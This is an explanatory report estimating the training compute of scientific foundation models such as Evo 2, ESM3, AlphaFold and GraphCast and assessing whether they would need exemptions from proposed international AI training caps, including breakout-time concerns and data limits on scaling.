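# Scientific foundation models as an exemption from AI training caps: size, skills and limits

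## What are scientific foundation models, and why might a training cap exempt them?

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network trained on scientific data, such as protein sequences, genomes, weather records or atomic structures, and then reused for many tasks in the same field. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn mostly from text and images and can attempt almost any task a person can describe in words. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

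Several groups have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a single AI model, because they fear that future frontier models could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Such a limit, called a training cap, is measured in arithmetic operations, so it applies equally to a network that predicts sentences and one that predicts proteins. Drafters therefore tend to allow narrow scientific work through an exemption (or carve-out), a clause that permits a class of training runs or research that the cap or a research ban would otherwise stop. Even if the exempted models are harmless, the clause may carry a risk if training them keeps the engineers and machines of frontier laboratories ready to resume frontier training.

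### Four models and the people who use them

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part. Laboratories often needed months or years of X-ray or microscope work to determine one shape. Structural biologists now use the predictions to plan experiments, and drug developers use them to see where a molecule might bind. More than two million people had used AlphaFold 2 by October 2024, when Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind were awarded a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

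Evo treats DNA roughly as a language model treats text. Given a stretch of genetic letters, it predicts the probability of each possible next letter. Geneticists can use it to compare the probabilities the model assigns to a normal gene and a mutated copy, since a mutation that makes the sequence much less probable is more likely to do harm. Bioengineers can use it to generate new sequences letter by letter, then test them in the laboratory. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, developed Evo with university partners and released a larger version, Evo 2, in 2025.

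GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, forecasts the weather. It takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to ten days. The full forecast takes about a minute on one chip, whereas conventional forecasting solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. GraphCast's users are mainly weather services. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run it experimentally, and the US weather agency NOAA used its own data to adapt it for a forecasting system that began operating in December 2025.

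In materials science, Meta's UMA (Universal Model for Atoms) takes a list of atoms and their positions and returns the energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom. Chemists otherwise calculate these values with quantum-mechanical simulations that can take hours or days, so a fast substitute lets them screen many more candidate catalysts or battery materials. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicts which crystals would be stable, and Microsoft's MatterGen proposes new crystals with properties the user specifies.

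The term "foundation model" fits some of these systems better than others. Evo and UMA serve many purposes from one set of trained weights, while GraphCast only forecasts the weather. None of them holds a conversation or makes plans, which is what matters to people who want to restrict AI selectively. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the gravest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would prevent that combination but keep what he calls Tool AI, which includes narrow systems for scientific prediction. However, he suggests that an expert virology system should face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive, which is more relevant to models of genomes and proteins than to weather models.

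### What a training cap counts

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps until its predictions fit the data. Each step consists of additions and multiplications, and one such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP. The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the number of calculations in a run and FLOPS, or FLOP/s, for the speed of the hardware.

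Developers usually split training into pre-training, the first and largest run on broad data, and post-training, which adapts the model or adds skills such as following instructions. NOAA's adaptation of GraphCast is a scientific example of post-training. Post-training can take far less computing, and a cap on new models alone would let a party keep improving the models it already had. One of the drafts discussed below therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, a tenth of its overall training limit.

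A single chip would take too long to finish a frontier training run. NVIDIA's H100, the usual yardstick, performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and at that rate it would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Developers therefore link thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one model. Chips in a cluster spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other, so developers get only a share of the full speed, called the utilisation. Clusters are also easy to spot, which is a large part of why a cap can be enforced. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined speed of 10,000 H100s) draw about 10 megawatts, and judges that satellites can reliably find a facility above that size if nobody tries to hide it.

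A cap on FLOP is an indirect way to limit what a model can do. The reason for capping FLOP is that developers can estimate it before training a model, whereas they learn the model's capabilities only afterward, when it may be too late. This argument comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. The team concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would need, and argues that the limit should therefore be low.

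### The caps in current proposals

That team proposes the strictest current figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would train under observation. Inspectors would check that these runs use only approved AI methods, such as those on a whitelist. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

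Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that four name a compute threshold. The table gives their figures. Its last column is a calculation added for scale, which assumes a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses, monitors or requires reports from | Time to reach the cap on 10,000 H100s |
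|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (the MIRI draft) | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | 29 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. MIRI estimates that a training run at its own limit would cost around a million dollars. It also calculates that 16 H100s, the largest group its draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would take 730 days to reach that limit. This assumes that the chips run constantly at their peak 16-bit speed or at half their peak 8-bit speed, which is higher. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the run would take five years.

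Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP to Al Ramiah and colleagues. But when Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss thresholds, they cite the figure as an example from regulatory proposals, an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny of runs that cross it. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the stricter reading deserves some weight, but the number is less settled than it appears in the table.

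The other qualification is that the total includes more than the main training run. Aguirre caps the computing behind any output of a model, which covers both training the model and running it. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* also counts data preparation and fine-tuning as part of training compute. The training data for a model like UMA come from quantum simulations that take a lot of computing. On a plain reading, those simulations would count as data preparation, so a model with a modest training run could have a much larger total.

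The proposed thresholds also change over time. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. By 2025 he and his co-authors had moved to 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Technical progress, however, is a reason to lower caps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a cap would have to fall tenfold roughly every two years to hold capabilities constant. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research on AI algorithms as well as training. If caps are lowered, a scientific project that fits comfortably under the first version might not fit under a later one.

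### Why exempt them, and what might go wrong

The argument for an exemption starts with the benefits that would be lost under a cap, such as better medicines, earlier storm warnings and new battery materials. Governments want these whatever they think about superintelligence, and models like the four above help to deliver them without being general. Aguirre goes further than most, arguing that physics and medicine already have capable researchers, who need powerful tools more than artificial colleagues, and that humanity could get almost everything it wants from AI through such tools. He admits that cures would come more slowly than superintelligence might deliver them, and he accepts the delay as a real drawback.

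An exemption could also help diplomatically, because states will join an agreement more readily if it leaves them something valuable. Al Ramiah and colleagues see a model for AI in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up weapons in exchange for access to nuclear power, medical isotopes and other peaceful uses. The MIRI draft partly follows this approach. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, and its technical body could authorise certain specialised training runs for medical and other purposes.

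How much a scientific model needs such a clause depends partly on the size of its training run. Aguirre puts AlphaFold's at a 100,000th of GPT-4's, which would place it well below every threshold in the table. If so, only much larger successors would need an exemption from the cap. Size matters less for an exemption from a research ban, because a small project can still produce a better training method, and a method invented for proteins may also work for text.

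The opposing worry is about breakout time, which is how long a party would need to complete the forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement. A long breakout time gives other states a chance to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues discuss it in terms of hardware. If the coalition dismantled the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft instead leaves the chips in place under monitoring so people can keep using existing AI. They acknowledge the concern that a state could then break out quickly, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement to compensate for that risk.

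The same reasoning can be extended to people, although Scher and colleagues don't do so themselves. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict, and they see this scarcity as an aid to verification because inspectors would have relatively few researchers to track. But it could also slow a breakout. A frontier team, meaning the researchers and engineers able to plan, run and repair the training of a frontier model, might scatter and get out of practice during a long halt, and a government that wanted to resume would have to rebuild the team even if its chips were ready. If its members had instead spent those years training ever larger models of proteins or the atmosphere on the same kind of cluster, they might need little time to switch back.

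Exempt projects could also keep large-scale training hardware in working order. The MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict features such as the bandwidth between chips, because large training runs typically use fast connections. A big scientific run may need the same connections, which would give its owner a lawful reason to keep them.

The benefit and the danger of an exemption both depend on how high the cap is. In March 2025, Aguirre described a limit of 10^27 FLOP as more compute than had been used to train any system up to then. Under that limit, licensed laboratories could keep training general-purpose models larger than GPT-4, and their teams would keep up their skills whether or not science was exempt. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would end that work, and exempt scientific projects could then be the only ones still doing large training runs.

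## How much computing do their training runs use?

The strictest current proposal, the MIRI draft, sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Three known scientific models would have needed an exemption from it: Evo 2, EDEN and ESM3, all trained on biological sequences. The best-known weather models used less than a hundredth of that limit. No scientific model whose total training compute is known reaches the higher caps of 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

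Few developers publish a FLOP total, so many of these comparisons rest on estimates. Analysts usually estimate compute from either the amount of data a model processed or the chips it ran on. The two methods can give results that differ by a factor of two or three, which is enough to change whether a model appears to exceed a cap.

### Estimating from parameters and tokens

Models like Evo 2 read their data as tokens, which are small units such as a piece of a word, an amino acid or a single letter of DNA. For each token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of its parameters (another name for weights). A prediction therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which costs about twice as much as the prediction. That makes 6 FLOP in all:

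training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the largest Evo 2 model has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches their published total. They note that this figure does not account for numerical precision or sequence length. Longer sequences require some additional computation.

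The formula uses the number of tokens the model processed, which can be larger than the number in its dataset. The two numbers seem to differ for ESM3, a protein model that can generate new proteins to order. Its developers report 98 billion parameters and more than 10^24 FLOP in Biohub's *ESM3*. Brixi and colleagues list 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP but only 771 billion tokens, which by the formula would give 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half as much. The likely explanation is that 771 billion is the number of distinct tokens and that the model went through them between two and three times.

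Some networks use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count when calculating training compute. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one and a half times Evo 2's total.

### Estimating from chips and time

Token counts are less help with a model like GraphCast. It has only about 37 million parameters, but it applies them again and again to points all over the globe, so a simple multiplication would badly understate the work. The alternative is to start with the hardware:

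training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

According to *GraphCast* (2022), training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. If these were fourth-generation TPUs, each could perform up to 275 trillion operations a second. Running all 32 at full speed for four weeks would use 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 8.5 × 10^21 at 40% utilisation.

The weak point of this estimate is that it assumes the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, a common assumption for a well-run cluster. Two biological models can be used to check it, because their token counts and the chips they were trained on are public. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes one of them, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and processed a trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 10^23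 FLOP. Its developers trained it on 768 NVIDIA A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At full speed, those chips could have performed 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the run achieved about 18% of their peak.

Evo 2 looks similar. NVIDIA's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* reports a cluster of 2,048 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would have finished the training run in about 32 days, but Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* says training took "several months". If that means three months, utilisation was about 14%. It was even lower relative to the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Evo 2 used for part of its training calculations.

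These figures may be low even if the chips ran well, because a period of months can include test runs, smaller versions of the model, breakdowns and pauses. Assuming 40% of peak speed over the whole calendar period probably overstates the computing that went into the final model. For xTrimoPGLM, that assumption gives 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the MIRI limit, while the estimate based on token count is safely below it. A treaty would have to specify which method applies.

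### The runs compared

The table orders the models by training FLOP where a total is available. "Reported" totals come from a model's developers or from the comparison by Brixi and colleagues. Estimates marked "from chips" assume 40% utilisation. They also assume peak speeds, in trillions of operations a second, of 312 for an A100, 990 for an H100, 123 for a third-generation TPU, 275 for a fourth-generation TPU and 459 for a fifth-generation TPU. Parameters, chips and times are reported values.

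| Model | Year | Parameters | Chips and time | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 2025 | 40.3 billion | 2,048 H100s, several months | 2.25 × 10^24, reported |
| EDEN (genomes) | 2026 | 28 billion | 1,008 NVIDIA Hopper chips | 1.95 × 10^24, reported |
| ESM3 (proteins) | 2024 | 98 billion | — | 1.07 × 10^24, reported |
| xTrimoPGLM (proteins) | 2023 | 100 billion | 768 A100s, 163 days | 6 × 10^23, estimated from tokens |
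| ESMC 6B (proteins) | 2026 | 6 billion | — | 2.4 × 10^23, reported |
| AlphaFold 3 (proteins) | 2024 | — | 256 A100s, about 20 days | 6 × 10^22, estimated from chips |
| GraphCast (weather) | 2022 | 37 million | 32 TPUs, about 4 weeks | 8.5 × 10^21, estimated from chips |
| Aurora (weather) | 2024 | 1.25 billion | 32 A100s, about 2.5 weeks | 6 to 9 × 10^21, estimated both ways |
| AlphaFold 2 (proteins) | 2021 | 93 million | 64 TPUs, about 11 days | 3 × 10^21, estimated from chips |
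| GenCast (weather) | 2023 | — | 32 TPUs, about 5 days | 2.5 × 10^21, estimated from chips |
| ORBIT (climate) | 2024 | up to 113 billion | 49,152 AMD chips in speed tests | — |
| AERIS (weather) | 2025 | up to 80 billion | 60,480 Intel chips in speed tests | — |
| UMA (materials) | 2025 | 1.4 billion, about 50 million active | — | around 10^22, rough estimate |
| MatterGen (materials) | 2025 | 47 million | — | below 10^22, rough estimate |
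| GNoME (materials) | 2023 | — | — | — |

EDEN is a family of DNA models from Basecamp Research, a company that collects genetic samples from remote places to train them. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that the largest model has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Basecamp Research gave a total of 1.95 × 10^24 in a January 2026 press release. Both figures are above the MIRI limit, so the difference doesn't matter much for an exemption. The company also called the run comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models, but Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of that class from Meta, took 3.64 × 10^25 FLOP by Brixi and colleagues' count, almost 19 times as much. The comparison holds only for a model trained with unusually little compute, such as DeepSeek V3.

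Newer models don't always use more training compute. Biohub (2026) released ESMC, its latest family of protein language models, in May 2026, and the largest version took less than a quarter of ESM3's training compute. Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf* lists 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP for that version and 2.17 × 10^22 and 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP for two smaller ones. The training run is also older than the release date suggests. Biohub's Sal Candido said in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that the team built ESMC about a year and a half earlier and spent the time since studying what the model had learned.

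AlphaFold took much less computing to train than its fame might suggest. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 64 chips, each roughly an eighth as fast as an H100. Aguirre puts AlphaFold at a 100,000th of GPT-4, which is probably too low. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make AlphaFold 2 about a 7,000th of it. AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA and drug molecules, took perhaps 20 times as much computing as AlphaFold 2. Models that predict one property, such as structure, generally need less computing than models that learn the whole "language" of proteins. Epoch AI puts the difference at about ten times for the largest of each kind.

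### Weather and materials

Microsoft's Aurora is the only weather model in the table with a useful check on its training compute estimate. *Geospatial Diffusion-based Evolution Synthesis (GeoDES) for Storm-Centered Weather Augmentation* (2026) estimates that a single Aurora prediction takes 651 trillion FLOP. The token count printed with the calculation is ten times too high for that answer, but the answer fits Aurora's design. Training on one example takes about three times as much computing as a prediction. Microsoft pre-trained the model for 150,000 steps with 32 examples in each, which gives a total of about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. The estimate from chips and time is 6 × 10^21. The two would agree if the chips had run at a little over 60% of peak speed, which is close to the 62% in the GeoDES calculation for Aurora's forecasts.

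A run of this size can still produce a leading forecasting system. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that Aurora outperformed the main high-resolution European forecast on more than 92% of the quantities compared. It also reports that, of the AI models tested, only Aurora predicted the sudden increase in wind speed in Storm Ciarán, which hit western Europe in November 2023.

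Other weather models took even less computing to train. *LaDCast* (2025) compares three by the number of days they would need on one H100. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day and would need 292 days to reach 10^22. Stormer took 64 H100-days, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and ArchesWeatherGen took 10.3. LaDCast's forecasting network took 5.3, but it works on compressed weather data, and the network that compresses the data took another 49. The whole system needed about ten times as much computing as the forecasting network. A developer could stay under a threshold by reporting only the smaller number, unless the rules counted every network that the final system depends on.

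Training compute is harder to estimate for the materials models because their networks repeat calculations for each atom's neighbours. UMA's training data contain about 30 billion atoms, and its largest version uses about 50 million parameters on any one structure. A single pass through the data would take at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP. If the neighbours multiply that by a few hundred and training takes several passes, the total is around 10^22 FLOP. This estimate could be off by a factor of ten but is unlikely to be off by a factor of a hundred. MatterGen is far smaller, with about 600,000 training crystals of up to 20 atoms each.

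GNoME's developers used quantum-mechanical simulations to check the crystals it proposed, then trained it again on the results. Those simulations would count as data preparation under Aguirre's rule. But they run partly on ordinary processors and often use higher-precision arithmetic than AI training does, so inspectors would have trouble combining the computing used for simulations and training into a meaningful total.

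### A fast machine is not a large run

The published computing figures for ORBIT and AERIS, two weather models from US national laboratories, are speeds, which give a training total only when multiplied by time. The speeds alone therefore don't show that these models are exceptions to the small size of weather models, even though both ran on some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

In *ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a climate model on 49,152 AMD chips in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. The version with 10 billion parameters reached 1.6 exaFLOPS, or 1.6 × 10^18 operations a second. The largest version, with 113 billion parameters, reached 0.68 exaFLOPS. They described this version as a thousand times larger than the previous largest climate foundation model. The tests measured how well the training software used the machine, and such tests need to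 run only long enough to measure the speed.

Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, used 10,080 nodes of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputer, also called Aurora. They sustained 10.21 exaFLOPS, which they describe as the highest speed so far for AI in science. About 26,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would match that speed. Their largest model has 80 billion parameters.

At that speed, the Argonne machine would perform 10^22 FLOP in 16 minutes, reach the MIRI limit in about 27 hours, and reach 10^25 FLOP in 11 days. So a scientific institution already has the hardware and software for a prohibited run, even if nobody there has carried one out.

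A full training run for the largest AERIS model could exceed 10^24 FLOP. AERIS treats every point on its global grid as a token, so each snapshot of the atmosphere is about a million tokens. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *GenCast* (2023) used 40 years of the same archive, which is about 58,000 snapshots at one every six hours. One pass through them with 80 billion parameters would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so about 34 passes would reach 10^24. The smallest AERIS model, with 1.3 billion parameters, would need about 2,000 passes. Whether AERIS falls below the threshold like GraphCast or above it like Evo 2 therefore depends on the size of the model.

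### The distance to frontier training

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of a frontier model's training compute was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Evo 2 used about 220 times less. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their training totals, so the true gap in 2026 may be wider.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, reached a similar result in 2026 from a much larger collection, its database of 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. It found that the largest training runs specific to biology were still two orders of magnitude smaller than frontier runs. Where training compute was available, it ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and about a fifth are adaptations of existing models.

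There could be larger runs that have not been made public. Epoch acknowledges that it knows little about what drug and biotechnology companies build in-house, and fewer than half of the 361 biology models in its earlier dataset had a compute estimate. Still, Epoch thinks it is unlikely to have missed any runs far above the trend, because large runs are expensive and their results attract attention. That reasoning seems right for academic groups and for companies like Basecamp that advertise their scale, but it is less convincing for a drug company with a good reason to keep its runs secret.

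Grok 4 is only one possible comparison. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 16 times as much training compute as Evo 2, and DeepSeek V3 took one and a half times as much. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model mentioned earlier, took less than twice as much in total. So although the largest genome model is tiny beside the current frontier, a team that can carry out a run of its size has enough computing to train a capable general-purpose model of early 2025. The factor of 220 is relevant to a state trying to catch up with the frontier, but the smaller ratios matter more to an inspector who wants to know what else an exempt cluster could do.

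The costs are correspondingly modest, although Epoch estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars, well above MIRI's figure of one million. At 40% utilisation, such a run needs about 700,000 hours of H100 time, or $1.4 million to $2.1 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. At the 14% utilisation suggested by Evo 2's dates, it would cost $4 million to $6 million. The two estimates may therefore differ largely because they include different amounts of the surrounding work.

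### Which models would need an exemption?

The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and by any reasonable count Evo 2 and EDEN would need an exemption. ESM3 exceeds the limit by only 7%, so a small change in how computing is counted could put it under. Its developers also added hundreds of millions of synthetic examples to its training data, including predicted protein structures. Counting the computing used to make those predictions would put ESM3 further over the limit.

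A larger group would fall in the draft's supervised range, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. It includes xTrimoPGLM, all three versions of ESMC and, on the estimate above, AlphaFold 3. So would the original Evo, at 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP, and the smaller Evo 2 model, whose 6.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens imply about 9 × 10^22. Epoch's review of biological sequence models had found more than a dozen within a factor of ten of 10^23 FLOP by early 2024. These projects would need permission but no exemption from the cap. If the coalition later lowered its cap to 10^23, xTrimoPGLM and the largest ESMC would also need an exemption.

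GraphCast, GenCast and AlphaFold 2 would probably need no exemption. GraphCast's training run stays below 10^22 FLOP if its chips ran at less than 47% of peak speed. Aurora is close enough to that limit that further training might push it over. Most of the models' hardware would also escape monitoring because the draft allows up to 16 H100s. GraphCast's 32 TPUs were together about as fast as nine H100s, Aurora's A100s about as fast as ten, and GenCast's TPUs about as fast as 15.

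Miotti's 2023 proposal would have regulated smaller training runs, starting at 10^21 FLOP. That threshold is below every known or estimated total in the table except perhaps MatterGen's, so the proposal would have covered even GenCast's five days of training.

The other current proposals would not restrict today's scientific models. Evo 2's training run would have to use more than four times as much compute to reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 400 times as much to reach 10^27. It would not need a licence under Aguirre's plan or *A Narrow Path*, since both start licensing at 10^25. An exemption from either plan's cap would currently apply to no scientific run whose total compute is known.

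## Could the runs grow enough to fill a frontier cluster?

The largest known scientific training run would occupy a frontier cluster for less than a day. Scientific runs would have to grow a few hundredfold to keep such a cluster busy for months, and most fields would probably run short of useful data first. Protein and genome models have the best chance of growing that much, because biologists can still collect many new sequences. Other kinds of scientific computing could fill a cluster more easily, but they give engineers little practice in large-scale training.

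### How long Evo 2 would occupy 100,000 chips

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, roughly the size of the largest single clusters of 2024. Each chip performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, or 396 trillion at 40% utilisation, so the cluster delivers about 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train:

2.25 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP a second) ≈ 56,000 seconds

That is between 15 and 16 hours, so the cluster could complete about 560 such runs in a year. Training Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take the same cluster nearly five months.

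One small run would not spread efficiently over so many chips. At each training step, the chips process a batch of examples and then combine their results into a single adjustment of the model's weights. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports training the ESMC protein models for 1.5 million steps, with 4.2 million tokens in each batch. Split among 100,000 chips, that is 42 tokens (amino acids) per chip, a small piece of one protein. At the cluster's full speed, a step of the largest ESMC model would last about four thousandths of a second. The chips would have to exchange adjustments to six billion parameters in that time, so they would spend most of the run waiting. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond some size the extra examples add little to each step.

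The owner would more likely divide the cluster. It has room for 48 groups of 2,048 chips, the number NVIDIA reported for Evo 2, and each group could finish a run the size of Evo 2's in about 32 days. Together they would produce about 550 finished genome models a year. A laboratory might want dozens of trial versions of a model, but it is hard to see what anyone would do with that many finished ones. Each group's engineers would also be working with only about 2,000 chips, which would do little to prepare them for a run on all 100,000.

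### Are there enough proteins and genomes?

A genome model on the scale of Grok 4 would take about 220 times Evo 2's compute. Language model developers usually increase parameters and training tokens roughly in step, because that tends to give the best result for a given amount of compute. Scaling Evo 2 this way would increase each about 15-fold, to some 600 billion parameters and 140 trillion letters of DNA. The largest genome projects have all used far less data. Evo 2 processed 9.3 trillion letters and EDEN 9.7 trillion, and *Pruning DNA Sequence* (Satter, Islam and Islam, 2026) gives 9 trillion for a third model, NTv3.

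The shortage is more severe for proteins. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* describes a collection of 3.4 billion proteins, containing 1.1 trillion amino acids, as the most expansive high-quality protein dataset to date. To use Grok 4's compute in one pass through that collection, a developer would need a model with 76 trillion parameters. With ten passes, the model would need 7.6 trillion, still nearly 80 times the size of ESM3. Biohub already seems to repeat its data. Its ESMC model processed 6.2 trillion tokens, but Latent Space's *ESM* puts the training set at 2.8 billion sequences. If those sequences are about as long as Profluent's on average, the model went through them roughly seven times.

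Public databases keep growing, but many of the new entries are close relatives of old ones. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested whether this growth helps. It took 14 versions of a small protein model, each trained on a different year's copy of the UniRef100 database from 2011 to 2024, and compared their predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Accuracy fell between the 2018 and 2021 versions, even though the database gained a billion sequences. The best version reached an average rank correlation of 0.38 with the measurements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Adding a simple statistical model fitted to a tenth of the measurements raised the correlation to 0.52.

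Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, because their accuracy still changes with the data. These changes could be partly noise, though, since the developers trained each version only once. The benefit from laboratory measurements is easier to interpret and suggests that measurements are scarcer than sequences. In *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models*, Ndung'u, Ward and Briney trained 15 antibody models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and they also describe such models as primarily limited by data. They estimate that matching the data to a model of just 650 million parameters would take about 5.5 million paired antibody sequences.

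Making the model larger doesn't always help either. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) found diminishing returns as protein models grew, and a plateau in their training loss, the error that training reduces. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2025) offers an explanation for one important task, predicting which mutations damage a protein. Larger models tend to assign higher probabilities to the natural sequence. When that probability becomes extreme, they rate nearly all mutations about the same, which makes it hard for a biologist to tell the harmful ones from the rest.

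DNA models may also need less computing. Satter and colleagues removed sequences from the training set once a model could predict them well, and cut data processing by up to 96% with little loss of performance. Removing the same share at random gave worse results. However, their largest model had only 500 million parameters, and the unpruned runs went through the data many times, 47 in one case and 28 in another. A 96% saving in those two cases would still leave the equivalent of one or two full passes, and the method removes nothing during the first pass. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that repeating DNA data many times helps much, but it doesn't show how much a model would gain from new sequences.

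Better designs can also reduce the compute needed. *dnaHNet* (2026) reports that StripedHyena 2, the design behind Evo 2, would need 3.75 times as much compute to predict DNA as accurately as the paper's new model. Developers could then reach the same accuracy with less compute or build a larger model. *dnaHNet* anticipates that genome models will grow towards a trillion parameters.

### The evidence that scale helps in biology

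Some of the strongest evidence for larger models comes from Biohub, which compared versions of ESM3 from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters on a difficult design task. Each version had to design proteins that fold to bring together particular amino acids that are far apart in the sequence. Larger versions solved more of these problems, and their advantage grew after further training on feedback about the quality of their designs.

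ESMC then improved steadily at predicting which amino acids touch in a folded protein as it grew to six billion parameters. Biohub calls this "non-diminishing returns" and expects more scaling to bring more improvement. In Latent Space's podcast interview *ESMFold2* (2026), Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, attributed the diminishing returns of ESM2, the earlier generation, to a lack of data. For ESMC, his team added billions of sequences from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or sewage, and the diminishing returns disappeared. Asked whether ten times as many proteins might remain to be found, he said he thought so but wasn't sure.

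Rives leads the laboratory that builds these models, so he has an interest in their continued growth, but other developers also report gains from larger models. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar et al., 2025) describes laboratory tests of proteins generated by Profluent's ProGen3 models. Larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of families, and they improved more with further training on laboratory results.

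These findings don't necessarily contradict the pessimistic ones, because the tasks differ. Larger models seem to be better at predicting structures and designing new proteins, but extra size seems to stop helping, or even to hurt, when a model must rank mutations without laboratory data. A developer interested in protein design would therefore have a real scientific reason to train a model larger than ESM3.

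The compute needed for each further improvement still rises quickly. Biohub reports linear scaling "across orders of magnitude", which means that each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same gain. Growing from Evo 2's compute to Grok 4's would bring a little more than two such gains.

### Weather and materials

Weather models learn mainly from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather such as ERA5. Training the largest AERIS model on one pass through 40 years of six-hourly ERA5 snapshots would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run with as much compute as Grok 4's would have to repeat that data about 17,000 times. Each new year adds only 1,460 snapshots to the roughly 58,000 in those 40 years.

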